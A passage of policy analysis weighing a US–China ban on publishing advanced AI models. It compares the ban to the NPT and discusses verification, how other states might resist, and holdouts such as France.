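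Comparing tests of advanced models, as Bessent proposed, could therefore help more than it seems to, because it could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. A ban on publishing models would also be much easier to verify than a limit on training them, since anyone can see when a model is available for download. However, by the time anyone detects a breach, the model has already spread.

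Other governments would probably see such a deal much as Argentina saw the NPT in 1968, because the two countries with the strongest models would be telling everyone else to do without them. A ban on publication that also bound American and Chinese companies would be easier to defend than a ban on possession, but those companies would still have private copies of their models. The deal would look fairer if it gave other countries supervised use of the same models and a say in which ones were too dangerous to publish.

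Most governments could do little to resist, because the two countries supply most of the models and chips they might turn to. Experience with the nuclear rules suggests that these governments would comply but help less with enforcement, for example by investigating smuggling less eagerly. The reduced help would matter more for limits on chips than for a ban on publication, which needs few inspectors.

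The exceptions would be countries whose developers could build a dangerous model themselves. France might object to a rule made in Washington and Beijing. The French developer Mistral has published many of its models, and France stayed outside the NPT until 1992, though it had promised in 1968 to behave as if it were a member. The nuclear regime could survive a few holdouts because North Korea's bomb did not give every other country one, but a single published model would be available to everyone.
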